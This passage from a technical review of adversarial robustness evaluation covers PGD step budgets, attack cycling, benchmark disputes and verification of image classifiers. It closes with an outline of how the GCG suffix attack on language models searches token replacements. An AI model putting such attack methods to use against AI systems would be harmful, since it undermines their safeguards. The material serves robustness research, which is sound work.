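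For example, suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2 and 6 brightness levels. Then ε₀ is 6, and the area for the combined results is the average of these changes, 3. An attack that needs 2, 2 and 6 levels has an area of 3.33, so its score is (6 − 3.33)/(6 − 3), or 0.89. The attack's final rank depends on its average score over several models.

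The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, tested on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Only a few attacks clearly outperformed the rest. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from running properly. A reported gain over an older attack can therefore come entirely from comparing against a poor implementation of it.

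AttackBench's score covers changes of every size up to ε₀, so the attack with the highest score isn't necessarily the strongest in a standard robustness test at a single size, such as ε = 8/255. AttackBench also runs each implementation with its default settings, so a bad default can lower the score of a good algorithm.

### How much of AutoAttack is necessary

Xie and colleagues also looked for a replacement for AutoAttack that needs less computation. They combined PMA with each of 16 other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models and measured how much further accuracy fell than with PMA alone. Adding Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points, adding FAB by at most 0.27 points, and adding targeted Auto-PGD by 0.05 to 0.52 points.

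On all 29 models, PMA and targeted Auto-PGD together gave an accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did, in a quarter of the time. For these models, a tester could therefore leave out FAB and Square Attack and replace the cross-entropy run with PMA.

Combining all 17 attacks lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.18 points more than AutoAttack did on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models. On the tenth, which mixes the outputs of several classifiers, the difference was 0.99 points. Adding FAB last made no difference on any of the ten.

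All 29 models were adversarially trained, and the combinations didn't include Square Attack or any other gradient-free attack. Leaving out Square Attack saves time when testing a familiar type of model, but it removes the main check for gradient masking when testing a new type.

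## 2025: how long the attack takes on each image

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) counted how many steps the attack took to break each image, which robust accuracy after 100 or 1,000 steps doesn't show. They found that PGD usually breaks an image within a few steps or not at all, and that many failed runs end up repeating the same few moves.

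They attacked twelve defended models from RobustBench, five for ImageNet, four for CIFAR-100 and three for CIFAR-10. The attack was plain PGD with cross-entropy loss. It started from the unaltered image, with a step size of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps. The radius ε was 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

### Most successful attacks take about three steps

When the attack succeeded, it took a median of three steps on eleven of the models and two on the twelfth. Three steps of ε/4 move a pixel by at most 0.75ε, so at least half of the broken images had an adversarial example within 0.75ε of the original. The attack also took a median of three steps on an undefended ImageNet network. These medians cover only the images that the attack broke, which were nearly all images on the undefended network but only 17% to 50% of the correctly classified images on the defended models.

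The mean number of steps for a successful attack was between 3 and 8, but a few images took much longer, and Doldo and colleagues mention that some need thousands. They also ran the attack on the seven CIFAR models with a limit of 500 steps. Comparing this with the longer run shows that, out of 10,000 test images, nine broke only after step 500 on one model, eight on another, one on a third and none on the other four.

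The mean number of steps also limits how many successes can be slow. Every success takes at least one step, so with a mean of 3.6, at most 2.6% of successes can have taken 100 steps or more. For the model with the highest mean, 8.0, the limit is 7%, or 2.8 points of robust accuracy. The real share must be lower, because this calculation assumes that all the other successes took a single step.

Almost all the computation went into images the attack never broke. On one ImageNet model, the full test took 29 million steps, and the successful attacks used about 35,000 of them.

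### Why failed runs go round in circles

A run that fails often returns to an image it has already visited and then repeats the same moves. This can happen when the loss has its maximum outside the ball. Take two pixels with changes u and v between −8 and 8, a step size of 2, which is ε/4, and the margin loss

L = 10 − (u − 12)² − (v − 1)²

The loss is highest at u = 12, v = 1. It is positive only within about 3.2 levels of that point, so every adversarial example has u above 8.8, and the image is robust within the ball.

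The gradient for u is positive everywhere in the ball. The gradient for v is positive below 1 and negative above 1. From the unaltered image, PGD visits these points (u, v):

(0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 0), (6, 2), (8, 0), (8, 2), (8, 0), …

From the fourth step on, the projection holds u at 8. The best value for v is 1, but each step moves v by 2, so it keeps jumping over 1. The run alternates between two points on the edge of the ball, both with a loss of −7.

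On real images, many pixels behave like u and a minority like v. Doldo and colleagues followed one image through an attack on a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled photographs, and compared the signs of the gradient at different steps. The cosine similarity settled at about 0.7 for neighbouring steps and at 1 for steps two apart, so the run was alternating between two images. A similarity of 0.7 means that 85% of the signs agree, so the gradient changed sign at every step for about 15% of the 3,072 values, or some 460. The others must have been at a limit, because a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign would otherwise keep moving.

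The fixed step size makes exact repetition possible. With steps of ε/4 from the unaltered image, a pixel can take only nine values between −ε and ε (slightly different ones if it is close to black or white). Two pixels have 81 possible positions, so a run that never succeeds must repeat one within 81 steps. For a CIFAR photograph, the number of positions has 2,932 digits, so the limit on positions cannot by itself explain why many runs repeat after about 40 steps. Doldo and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the ball matters, because in high dimensions nearly all of its volume lies close to the edge, and they saw no cycles in the interior.

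The simplest cycles alternate between two images. Cycles of four or more images were much more common on the CIFAR models than on the ImageNet models. Some cycles started late. On Carmon and colleagues' network, one run began to alternate between two images after 845 steps, and another entered a cycle of four after 934.

*Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that ordinary training can also cycle when the step size is large and fixed. It constructs a two-dimensional dataset on which training from a whole region of starting points can end up alternating between two settings of the weights, even though the steps, unlike sign steps, shrink as the slope does.

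### What a repeated image proves

Plain PGD computes the next image from the current one and nothing else. If F stands for one gradient step followed by the projection, then

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ)

If the run reaches the same image at steps 40 and 42, it will alternate between the images from steps 40 and 41 forever. The model has already classified both correctly, so running more steps will not make the attack succeed.

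The argument holds only if F stays the same throughout the run, so it doesn't apply to attacks on random models or to Auto-PGD. An Auto-PGD run can pass through the same image twice and leave it in different directions, because the attack uses momentum and changes its step size.

A cycle rules out success only for one combination of starting point, step size and loss. If the constant in the two-pixel example is 16.5 instead of 10, the loss at (8, 1) is +0.5, so the ball contains an adversarial example. The gradients are unchanged, so the run from the unaltered image still alternates between (8, 0) and (8, 2), where the loss is −0.5. A step size of 1 reaches (8, 1) in eight steps. Even with a step size of 2, about 71% of random starting points lead to success, because v then alternates between other values.

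### Stopping at the first repetition

Doldo and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. After every step, their program does the following:

- If the model misclassifies the new image, it stops and counts the image as broken.
- If the run has already visited this image, it stops and counts the run as failed.
- Otherwise it records the image and continues, up to the limit.

To save memory, the program stores only a short fingerprint of each image. It multiplies the changes to the pixels by a fixed list of random numbers, adds the products and stores a code computed from the sum. Two different images could have the same fingerprint by chance, which would stop a run too early. But on all twelve models, robust accuracy was identical with and without the stopping rule.

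The table shows how long the attacks ran and how many steps the rule saved. The names refer to network designs or defences, except for Carmon and colleagues' network.

| Model | Median steps, successful attacks | Median steps, failed attacks | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 3 | 82 | 91% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 3 | 79 | 91% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 3 | 88 | 90% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 3 | 578 | 42% |
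| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 3 | 72 | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing, extra training data | 2 | 1,000 | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 3 | 1,000 | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 3 | 37 | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 3 | 34 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 3 | 442 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 3 | 40 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 3 | 33 | 96% |

On eight of the models, at least half of the failed runs began to repeat within 90 steps. On most models, the share of time saved was close to the share of steps saved. On the two models with adaptive smoothing, the rule saved less than 2% of the steps, and the extra checks made the test up to 2% slower.

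According to RobustBench, both of these models combine two networks through a third, which controls how to mix their outputs. The mixing network may keep the gradients changing, but the experiment doesn't test this. MixedNUTS also combines networks, and its failed runs repeated quickly, so combining networks does not in itself prevent cycles.

The rule saves more steps when the step limit is higher. A run that starts repeating after 37 steps wastes 963 steps if the limit is 1,000, but only 63 if the limit is 100. With a limit of 100, the rule saved between 20% and 60% of the steps on several models.

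They also depend on the program used for comparison, which in this test already stopped as soon as it fooled the model. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD functions in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, do not check for success during a run. For the adaptive smoothing model with extra training data, such a function would take 8.5 million steps on the correctly classified images. Stopping at the first success cuts this almost in half, to 4.5 million, even though cycles are rare for this model.

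Unlike the doubling test, cycle detection gives a result for each image and shortens the run. It also reveals some stalled attacks that pass the doubling test. In the earlier single-pixel example, the attack alternates between 0 and 6, and cycle detection stops it after three steps. The tester then has a reason to try another step size or starting point. If a run reaches the step limit without repeating, the tester still needs the doubling test. On the two models with adaptive smoothing, doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

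Doldo and colleagues also tried using the saved steps for restarts. Whenever a run began to repeat, the attack restarted from a new random point, until it had used 500 steps in total. On the four CIFAR models where cycles formed quickly, this took 11 to 14 times as many steps as a single run on the images that survived, but lowered accuracy by only a further 0.25 to 0.34 points. So for these models, a single run found nearly everything this attack could find.

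### The disputed comparison with Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues also claim that PGD with a fixed step size is often stronger than Auto-PGD. They compared the attacks on the seven CIFAR models, using cross-entropy loss and up to 500 steps per image. For Auto-PGD, they used AutoAttack's code with five random restarts. The last column adds the AutoAttack results from RobustBench.

| Model | PGD, one run | PGD, restart after each cycle | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
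|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing, extra training data | 45.02% | 45.03% | 56.48% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 40.30% | 40.33% | 51.01% | 35.15% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 38.68% | 38.46% | 35.08% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 47.85% | 48.41% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 62.02% | 61.92% | 69.35% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 58.78% | 70.09% | 57.58% |
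| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 59.61% | 59.34% | 58.38% | 56.66% |

A single run of PGD gave a lower accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of the seven models, and on four of them the difference was between 7 and 12 points. Earlier results contradict at least one of these large differences. On Carmon and colleagues' network, Croce and Hein measured 61.74% with a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD and 61.47% with five runs. They measured 61.86% for PGD with a step size of ε/4, close to the 62.02% in the table, but the two papers' Auto-PGD results differ by almost eight points.

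The higher figure for Auto-PGD is probably wrong. Croce and Hein reduced the same network's accuracy to 66.63% with Square Attack, which is a random search. Plain PGD's results show that the network's gradients are useful, so 500 steps of a gradient attack should do at least as well. There was probably a fault in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, but its cause is unknown.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) later tested another of the seven models, the CIFAR-100 WideResNet-70-16, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. They ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and measured 48.12%. This is close to the table's 48.41% for Auto-PGD and 48.19% for PGD, so the two attacks are about equally strong on that network. They did not test the other three models with large differences, so those figures remain unconfirmed.

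Three models had no suspicious result. Auto-PGD gave lower accuracy than a single run of PGD on two of them, by 0.5 and 1.2 points, and higher accuracy on the third, by 0.2 points. This fits the small average advantage Croce and Hein found for Auto-PGD and doesn't support the claim that a fixed step is often stronger.

Doldo and colleagues have a better argument about how the original comparison used its budget. Croce and Hein gave PGD five runs of 100 steps. If runs begin to repeat after 35 steps, nearly two thirds of each run is wasted, and an attack that restarted as soon as it began to repeat could try about 14 starting points instead of five. In the experiments, such restarts gained at most 0.34 points over a single run, and they would probably gain less over five ordinary restarts. A gain that small could still change which attack did better on models where the two were nearly equal.

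### The remaining gap to AutoAttack

After 1,000 steps, PGD came within 1 point of RobustBench's results on four of the five ImageNet models. It came within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. Doldo and colleagues suggest that fixed-step PGD may give tighter estimates on images with more pixels. But the radius for ImageNet was also half as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size. PGD also isn't always this close on ImageNet. On an older network at the same radius, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 31.4% with PGD and 27.6% with AutoAttack, using 1,000 images.

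On CIFAR-100, much of the gap between Auto-PGD and AutoAttack can come from the loss. Doldo and colleagues reported only cross-entropy results for Auto-PGD because they had seen little difference with the DLR loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found a large difference on the WideResNet-70-16. With 100 steps per run, Auto-PGD lowered the model's accuracy to 48.12% with cross-entropy, 43.92% with DLR and 42.70% with the targeted DLR loss. AutoAttack lowered it to 42.67%, so changing the loss closed almost the entire gap.

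They then looked for an attack that, unlike the targeted attack, doesn't need a separate run for each target class. Their best version uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient, moves each image away from an unlikely wrong class for the first few steps, and then switches to the untargeted DLR loss. A single 100-step run lowered accuracy to 42.88% in about a sixth of the targeted attack's time. PGD with cross-entropy left the same network at 48.19% after up to 1,000 steps. Its failed runs began to repeat after a median of 34 steps, so a higher step limit could not have closed this gap.

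## 2017 to 2026: does adversarial training slow the attack or move the boundary?

PGD usually breaks an image within a few steps or not at all, so robust accuracy depends on why it fails on the rest. Let d be an image's minimum distance, the smallest change per pixel that makes the model misclassify it. Adversarial training could explain the failures in two ways:

- It moves the boundary. The distance d grows past ε, so the ball contains no adversarial example and no attack can succeed.
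- It makes the search harder. The distance d is still at most ε, but PGD needs more steps or restarts to find an adversarial example, or gets stuck on every run.

Robust accuracy under PGD rises whether adversarial training slows the attack or moves the decision boundary farther from the images, but only moving the boundary makes the model more robust. Both can happen in the same model, on different images.

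### Steps and distance in a linear model

Suppose that the logits are linear within the ball and that only one wrong class can overtake the correct one. Let m be the correct class's lead over that class, and let g be the sum of the absolute slopes of this lead over all pixels. Changing every pixel by r in its most damaging direction lowers the lead by r · g, so the lead disappears at

d = m / g

This is the estimate that Shafahi and colleagues used for logit squeezing. One sign step from the original image lowers the lead by α · g, so the attack crosses the boundary after about

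m / (α · g) = d / α

steps, rounded up. After ε/α steps, every pixel is at the edge of its range and the image stops moving. For ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, this happens after four steps.

| Minimum distance | d / α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.5 | broken at the first step |
| 5/255 | 2.5 | broken at the third step |
| 10/255 | 5 | never broken |

In the last case, the correct class still has a fifth of its original lead when the image reaches the corner of the ball, and further steps change nothing.

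In this model, moving the boundary from 1/255 to 5/255 also slows the attack, from one step to three. But an attack that succeeds does so within ε/α steps, or 2ε/α from a random start, because a pixel may begin at the wrong edge of its allowed range. If an attack succeeds only after 50 or 500 steps, the loss must be curved, or the strongest wrong class must have changed during the run.

### How linear trained networks are

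Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far real networks depart from this simple case. They used the largest error that a linear prediction of the loss makes anywhere in the ball:

γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − Σ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ |

They trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design on PGD attacks with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps at ε = 8/255, and tracked γ during training. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, so the loss was strongly curved. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. The loss was cross-entropy, which is at least 0.69 whenever the network misclassifies an image. An error of 0.1 in the linear prediction of the loss therefore matters only for images close to that threshold, while an error of 10 makes the prediction useless.

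Qin and colleagues also proved that the loss anywhere in the ball is at most

L(x) + ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ| + γ

If the slopes and γ are both small, the ball contains no point with a high loss, so its adversarial examples are gone, not just harder to find. This supports the view that adversarial training with enough steps moves the boundary. It isn't proof, because finding γ also requires a search. Qin and colleagues used 50 gradient steps, and if those steps missed a narrow peak, the loss would look more linear than it is.

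They then added γ to the training loss as a penalty. One adversarially trained network was 56.76% accurate under a weak 20-step attack and 48.79% under their strongest attack, which aimed at each wrong class in turn. A network of the same design trained with the penalty was less accurate under the weak attack (54.24%) but more accurate under the strong one (51.13%). The adversarially trained network's 8-point drop doesn't measure curvature alone, since aiming at each class can help even against a linear classifier.

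### Training on a single step

Training a network on a one-step attack can make it resist that attack without moving the boundary. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, for example, resisted FGSM but not seven steps of PGD. Later researchers found that this failure can appear suddenly in the middle of training and named it catastrophic overfitting.

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, trace the attempts to prevent it. Wong and colleagues added a random step before the FGSM step, which seemed to be enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then found that the failure came back at larger radii. In de Jorge and colleagues' own tests, training with the random step failed at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 6/255 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

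After the failure, the gradients around an image differ widely in direction, and the loss peaks sharply along the FGSM direction. As in the earlier single-pixel example, FGSM jumps over adversarial examples that a slightly longer attack with smaller steps finds.

One-step training can also produce real robustness. de Jorge and colleagues add random noise of up to 2ε to each training image, then take a full FGSM step from there. They don't clip the result back to the ball, because clipping undoes part of the gradient step. Their networks avoided the failure and stayed robust under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. They matched or beat an earlier method that penalises misaligned gradients, with a third of the training compute. The loss around the images also lacked the sharp peak. The number of training steps therefore matters less than whether the loss stays smooth enough for those steps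 to reach its high points.

### Proof that the boundary moved

When an attack fails, it is unclear whether adversarial training moved the boundary or made the search harder. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) therefore measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example with Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. They started with the distance reached by a gradient attack, then narrowed the range until they knew the true minimum to within 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

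Such proofs take so much computation that the networks had to be tiny. Each had three layers and fewer than 100 hidden units, and classified MNIST digits. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training with PGD. For ten images and nine target classes each, Carlini and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produced the target class. Reluplex finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases, with these averages:

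| Network | Distance found by the attack | True minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| adversarial training | 0.180 | 0.165 |

Adversarial training made the true minimum distance 4.2 times as large, which proves that it moved the boundary. This result holds against every possible attack on these images and target classes.

If adversarial training had made the search harder, the attack would have overestimated the distance by more on the adversarially trained network. In the same figures, the true minimum was on average about 12% below the attack's result on the ordinary network and 11% below it on the adversarially trained one, so the attack did about equally well on both. The attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which uses gradients to make the change as small as possible, so the result may not carry over exactly to PGD with a fixed radius.

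In seven of the 35 cases, though, the minimum distance was smaller on the adversarially trained network, by 12.8% on average. For one image of a 9, the true minimum distance on that network was 21% to 47% lower than the distance the attack found, depending on the target class. In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Random steps before the attack didn't help much, but a small step towards the known solution did.

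In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) describe a program that could check a whole test set for robustness. Each unit in their networks is either off or linear, so the whole network is linear once it is known which units are off. The program rules out most combinations of off and linear units in advance and searches the rest. It was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

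One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and was adversarially trained with 200 steps of PGD. For each of the 10,000 test images, the program either found an adversarial example at ε = 0.1 or proved that none exists. The true robust accuracy was 90.26%, compared with 90.97% under PGD. The boundary really was outside the ball for about nine images in ten, and PGD missed adversarial examples for only 71.

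### Which adversarial examples PGD misses

PGD missed adversarial examples far more often on some of Tjeng and colleagues' other networks. The table covers four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different radius and attacked at that radius. The last column is the share of images PGD failed to break, out of those that the network classified correctly and that had an adversarial example.

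| Radius | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

At the largest radius, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

Tjeng and colleagues then grouped the breakable images by minimum distance and ran PGD once on each from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε.

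A linear model wouldn't show this decline, because PGD would reach the best corner of the ball and break every image with d below ε. A few misleading gradients are enough to change that. Suppose that at the end of a run, pixels with a share w of the total slope are at the wrong edge. The attack then lowers the correct class's lead by (1 − 2w) · ε · g, so it succeeds only if

d ≤ (1 − 2w) · ε

If w is 5%, the attack misses every image whose minimum distance is between 0.9ε and ε, but still breaks all the closer ones. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network so that as many images as possible have minimum distances just below ε. The network would look robust under PGD even though adversarial examples exist within ε.

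They also compared images with the same minimum distance on different networks. When that distance was well below both radii, PGD was consistently more successful on the network trained for the smaller radius. Part of the difference may arise because random starting points lie further from the original image in a larger ball. The result suggests that training for a larger radius can also make the search harder.

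This is the most direct evidence for a harder search, but all four networks had certified training, not adversarial training. Certified training lowers a provable upper bound on the worst loss and uses no PGD examples. PGD missed 12% of the breakable images on the adversarially trained network with a true accuracy of 90.26%, about the same share as on the certified network with the same radius.

### Longer attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

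Exact verification is still infeasible for large networks, so the evidence for them comes from comparing attacks. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) tested adversarially trained networks first with the number of PGD steps used in training (50 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10) and then with stronger attacks. The table gives average robust accuracy over several training runs.

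| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, VGG, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as in training | 91.42% | 43.78% | 45.00% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 89.14% | 43.81% | 45.03% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 84.82% | 41.82% | 42.74% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, 100 steps | 85.30% | 41.35% | 43.40% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 evaluations | 80.42% | 45.63% | 49.41% |

On CIFAR-10, ten times as many steps made no difference. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by about another two points, and the gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than every gradient attack. These results would be expected if the boundary had moved and the gradients were still useful, but they can't rule out adversarial examples that all of these attacks miss.

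On MNIST, doubling the steps lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and Auto-PGD lowered it by several more. Square Attack lowered accuracy by 4.4 points more than the best gradient attack, a strong sign of gradient masking. Adversarial training at this large radius had evidently made the gradient search harder. But the model still classified about 80% of the images correctly under every attack. By contrast, logit squeezing had mostly slowed the attack, and the MNIST model trained with it classified hardly any images correctly, even at a smaller radius.

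Most of Liu and colleagues' paper is about a different difficulty. They show that adversarial training makes the loss less smooth as a function of the network's weights. A tiny change to the weights can move the worst adversarial example to another part of the ball, so the training gradient can jump, which slows training, especially at large radii. The loss can still be smooth as a function of the image, which is what matters to an attacker once training is over.

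Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, analysed the attacker's search. They proved that gradient ascent with a small step size η comes close to a local maximum of the loss within a number of steps proportional to 1/η², so halving the step size quadruples this limit. The maximum lies on the surface of the ball with high probability, and the maxima are more alike when the inputs are scaled down. They offer this as a partial explanation for why Mądry and colleagues found similar final losses from 100,000 random starts.

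The theorem covers two-layer networks with random weights, so it explains why a gradient attack can be fast before training, but not how adversarial training changes the attack's speed. It also assumes a squared loss, a small ℓ2 ball and a network whose width grows in proportion to the number of input values to the power 2.5. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, that width is about 500 million multiplied by an unspecified constant. Reaching a local maximum of the loss also doesn't guarantee an adversarial example.

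### Using the number of steps as a distance

If the loss is nearly linear, the number of steps PGD needs to cause a misclassification roughly measures an image's distance from the boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a training method on this idea in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. They argued that networks don't have enough capacity to fit every attacked image equally well, so training should concentrate on images close to the boundary.

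During training, their method counts the steps κ for which the model still classifies an image correctly under PGD, up to a limit K, and takes κ · α as the distance. One of their formulas for the image's weight in the training loss is

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

where λ is a constant. If λ is 0 and K is 10, an image that PGD breaks after three steps has a weight of 0.98, one that lasts five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has less than 0.0001. The last kind hardly influences training at all.

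With α = 2/255, an image that survives ten steps gets an estimated distance of 20/255, even though the projection keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. For that image, the step count shows only that this attack failed. In the linear example, the estimate would be fairly accurate for an image with d = 5/255, but it would be 20/255 for both d = 9/255 and d = 50/255.

In the first results, the new weights appeared to improve robustness. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 53.76% with the new weights and 46.73% with ordinary adversarial training. Under five runs of 40 steps, the figures were 50.32% and 46.08%.

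In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network and changed the attack only by multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy loss. This scaling doesn't change any prediction.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | Same, logits × 10 | PGD 40×5 | Same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
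| geometry-aware | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

The columns without scaling repeat Zhang and colleagues' figures. Scaling made the attack weaker on the network with ordinary adversarial training and much stronger on the geometry-aware network, which was then the less robust of the two. The boundary had always been inside the ball for about a tenth of all test images, but a run of 200 steps with a very small step size had not revealed this because it hardly lowered accuracy.

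Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger gradients after scaling. That can't be the whole reason, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. More likely, the effect arises because cross-entropy weights the direction towards each wrong class by its probability. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights for dog and truck are 0.33 and 0.27, and the attack pushes almost equally towards both. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the weights to 0.12 and 0.016, so the attack pushes mostly towards dog. Training that gives little weight to the safest images does less to spread the logits far apart, which would make the network vulnerable to this scaling.

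Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, criticised using the number of PGD steps needed to break an image as a measure of its robustness. On one image, PGD stopped making progress at about step 14 and still hadn't succeeded at step 50, so the count was 50 and the image looked very robust. An attack with momentum and a search for the best step size broke the same image at step 15. The count therefore depends on the path of the attack as well as on the image. With a limit of ten steps, some images with a count of ten were easy to break in another way, but the training gave them almost no weight.

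Wang and colleagues replaced the count with the difference between the probabilities of the correct class and the strongest wrong class. This difference is continuous and doesn't depend on the attack's path. But *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* later found that both methods tended to lose accuracy as the attack scaled up the logits.

That 2022 paper tried scales from 0.1 to 100. Its results suggest that the weakness comes from weighting images unequally, regardless of which distance measure sets the weights.

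### What step counts leave out

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) also uses step counts to compare models. It describes two small networks adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their average loss curves over 20 PGD steps were almost the same, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. The paper concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

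However, the paper recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, a different radius from the one used for those accuracies. At ε = 0.1, the two robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%. Both the curves and the robustness were similar at that radius, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion.

At ε = 0.1, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the first step was 0.76 for the network trained at the smaller radius and 0.20 for the one trained at the larger radius. The similarity would be 1 in a linear model, so the second network was less linear near its images. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding that PGD has more trouble with such networks. The study did not run a stronger attack, which could have shown whether the 68.24% figure is too high.

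The paper recommends the number of steps to failure as the clearest way to tell the models apart. But its histograms put images that PGD never broke at the last step, so the bar there mostly repeats the robust accuracy. Judging by the robust accuracies, about 85% and 89% of correctly classified images survived at ε = 0.1, so only a small minority had an actual number of steps to failure.

Leaving the survivors out causes a different problem. Take 100 images in a linear model with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, with minimum distances spread evenly between 0 and 8/255. PGD breaks 25 images at each of the first four steps, so the average is 2.5 steps. Two kinds of training could then raise robust accuracy from 0% to 50%:

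- Training doubles every distance. Half of the images are now outside PGD's reach, and the distances of the other 50 are again spread evenly between 0 and 8/255. The average for successful attacks is still 2.5 steps.
- Training leaves every distance unchanged but bends the loss so that PGD gets stuck on the 50 images furthest from the boundary. PGD breaks the rest in one or two steps, and the average falls to 1.5.

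In the first case, the model is much more robust and the step count hasn't changed. In the second, the search is harder, yet the successful attacks look faster. Either explanation is therefore compatible with the median of three steps found in the 2025 tests, both for an undefended ImageNet network and for most defended models.

A fair test would need images that are all known to be breakable. A tester could train two small networks of the same design, one normally and one with PGD, and compute each test image's exact minimum distance d on both. Comparing these distances would show how far the boundary had moved. The tester would then attack each image within a ball of radius 1.1d around it, using a step size of a quarter of that radius.

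Every ball would contain an adversarial example, so an attack could fail only because the search missed it. The tester would run the attack from several random points and plot the share of all images broken against the number of steps. In a linear model, an attack from the original image would break every image by the fourth step. If the curves for the two networks were the same, adversarial training would only have moved the boundary. If the curve for the adversarially trained network rose more slowly or levelled off lower, training would also have made the search harder.

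For large networks, the tester would have to replace d with the smallest successful change any known attack has found, as AttackBench does in its scores. The test could then show that PGD is slower than other attacks on one of the networks. It couldn't detect adversarial examples that every known attack misses, because the tester would overestimate the minimum distance for those images and give PGD a larger ball to search.

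## 2023 to 2026: step budgets against language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attack can change a token only by replacing it with a different one, so text has no direct equivalent of the small changes PGD makes to a pixel's brightness. As a result, each step of an attack on text takes many more runs of the model.

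### What one step does

Most measurements use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a prompt and changes the suffix step by step. Inside the model, every token corresponds to a list of numbers, its embedding, so the loss has a gradient g with respect to the input. The attack uses it to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another:

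estimated change in loss = g · (new embedding − old embedding)

Like FGSM, this estimate treats the loss as linear over a long distance, so it can be badly wrong. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist of replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. With ten tokens in the suffix and a vocabulary of 50,000, about 500,000 single-token replacements are possible, and each step typically tests 128 to 512 of them.

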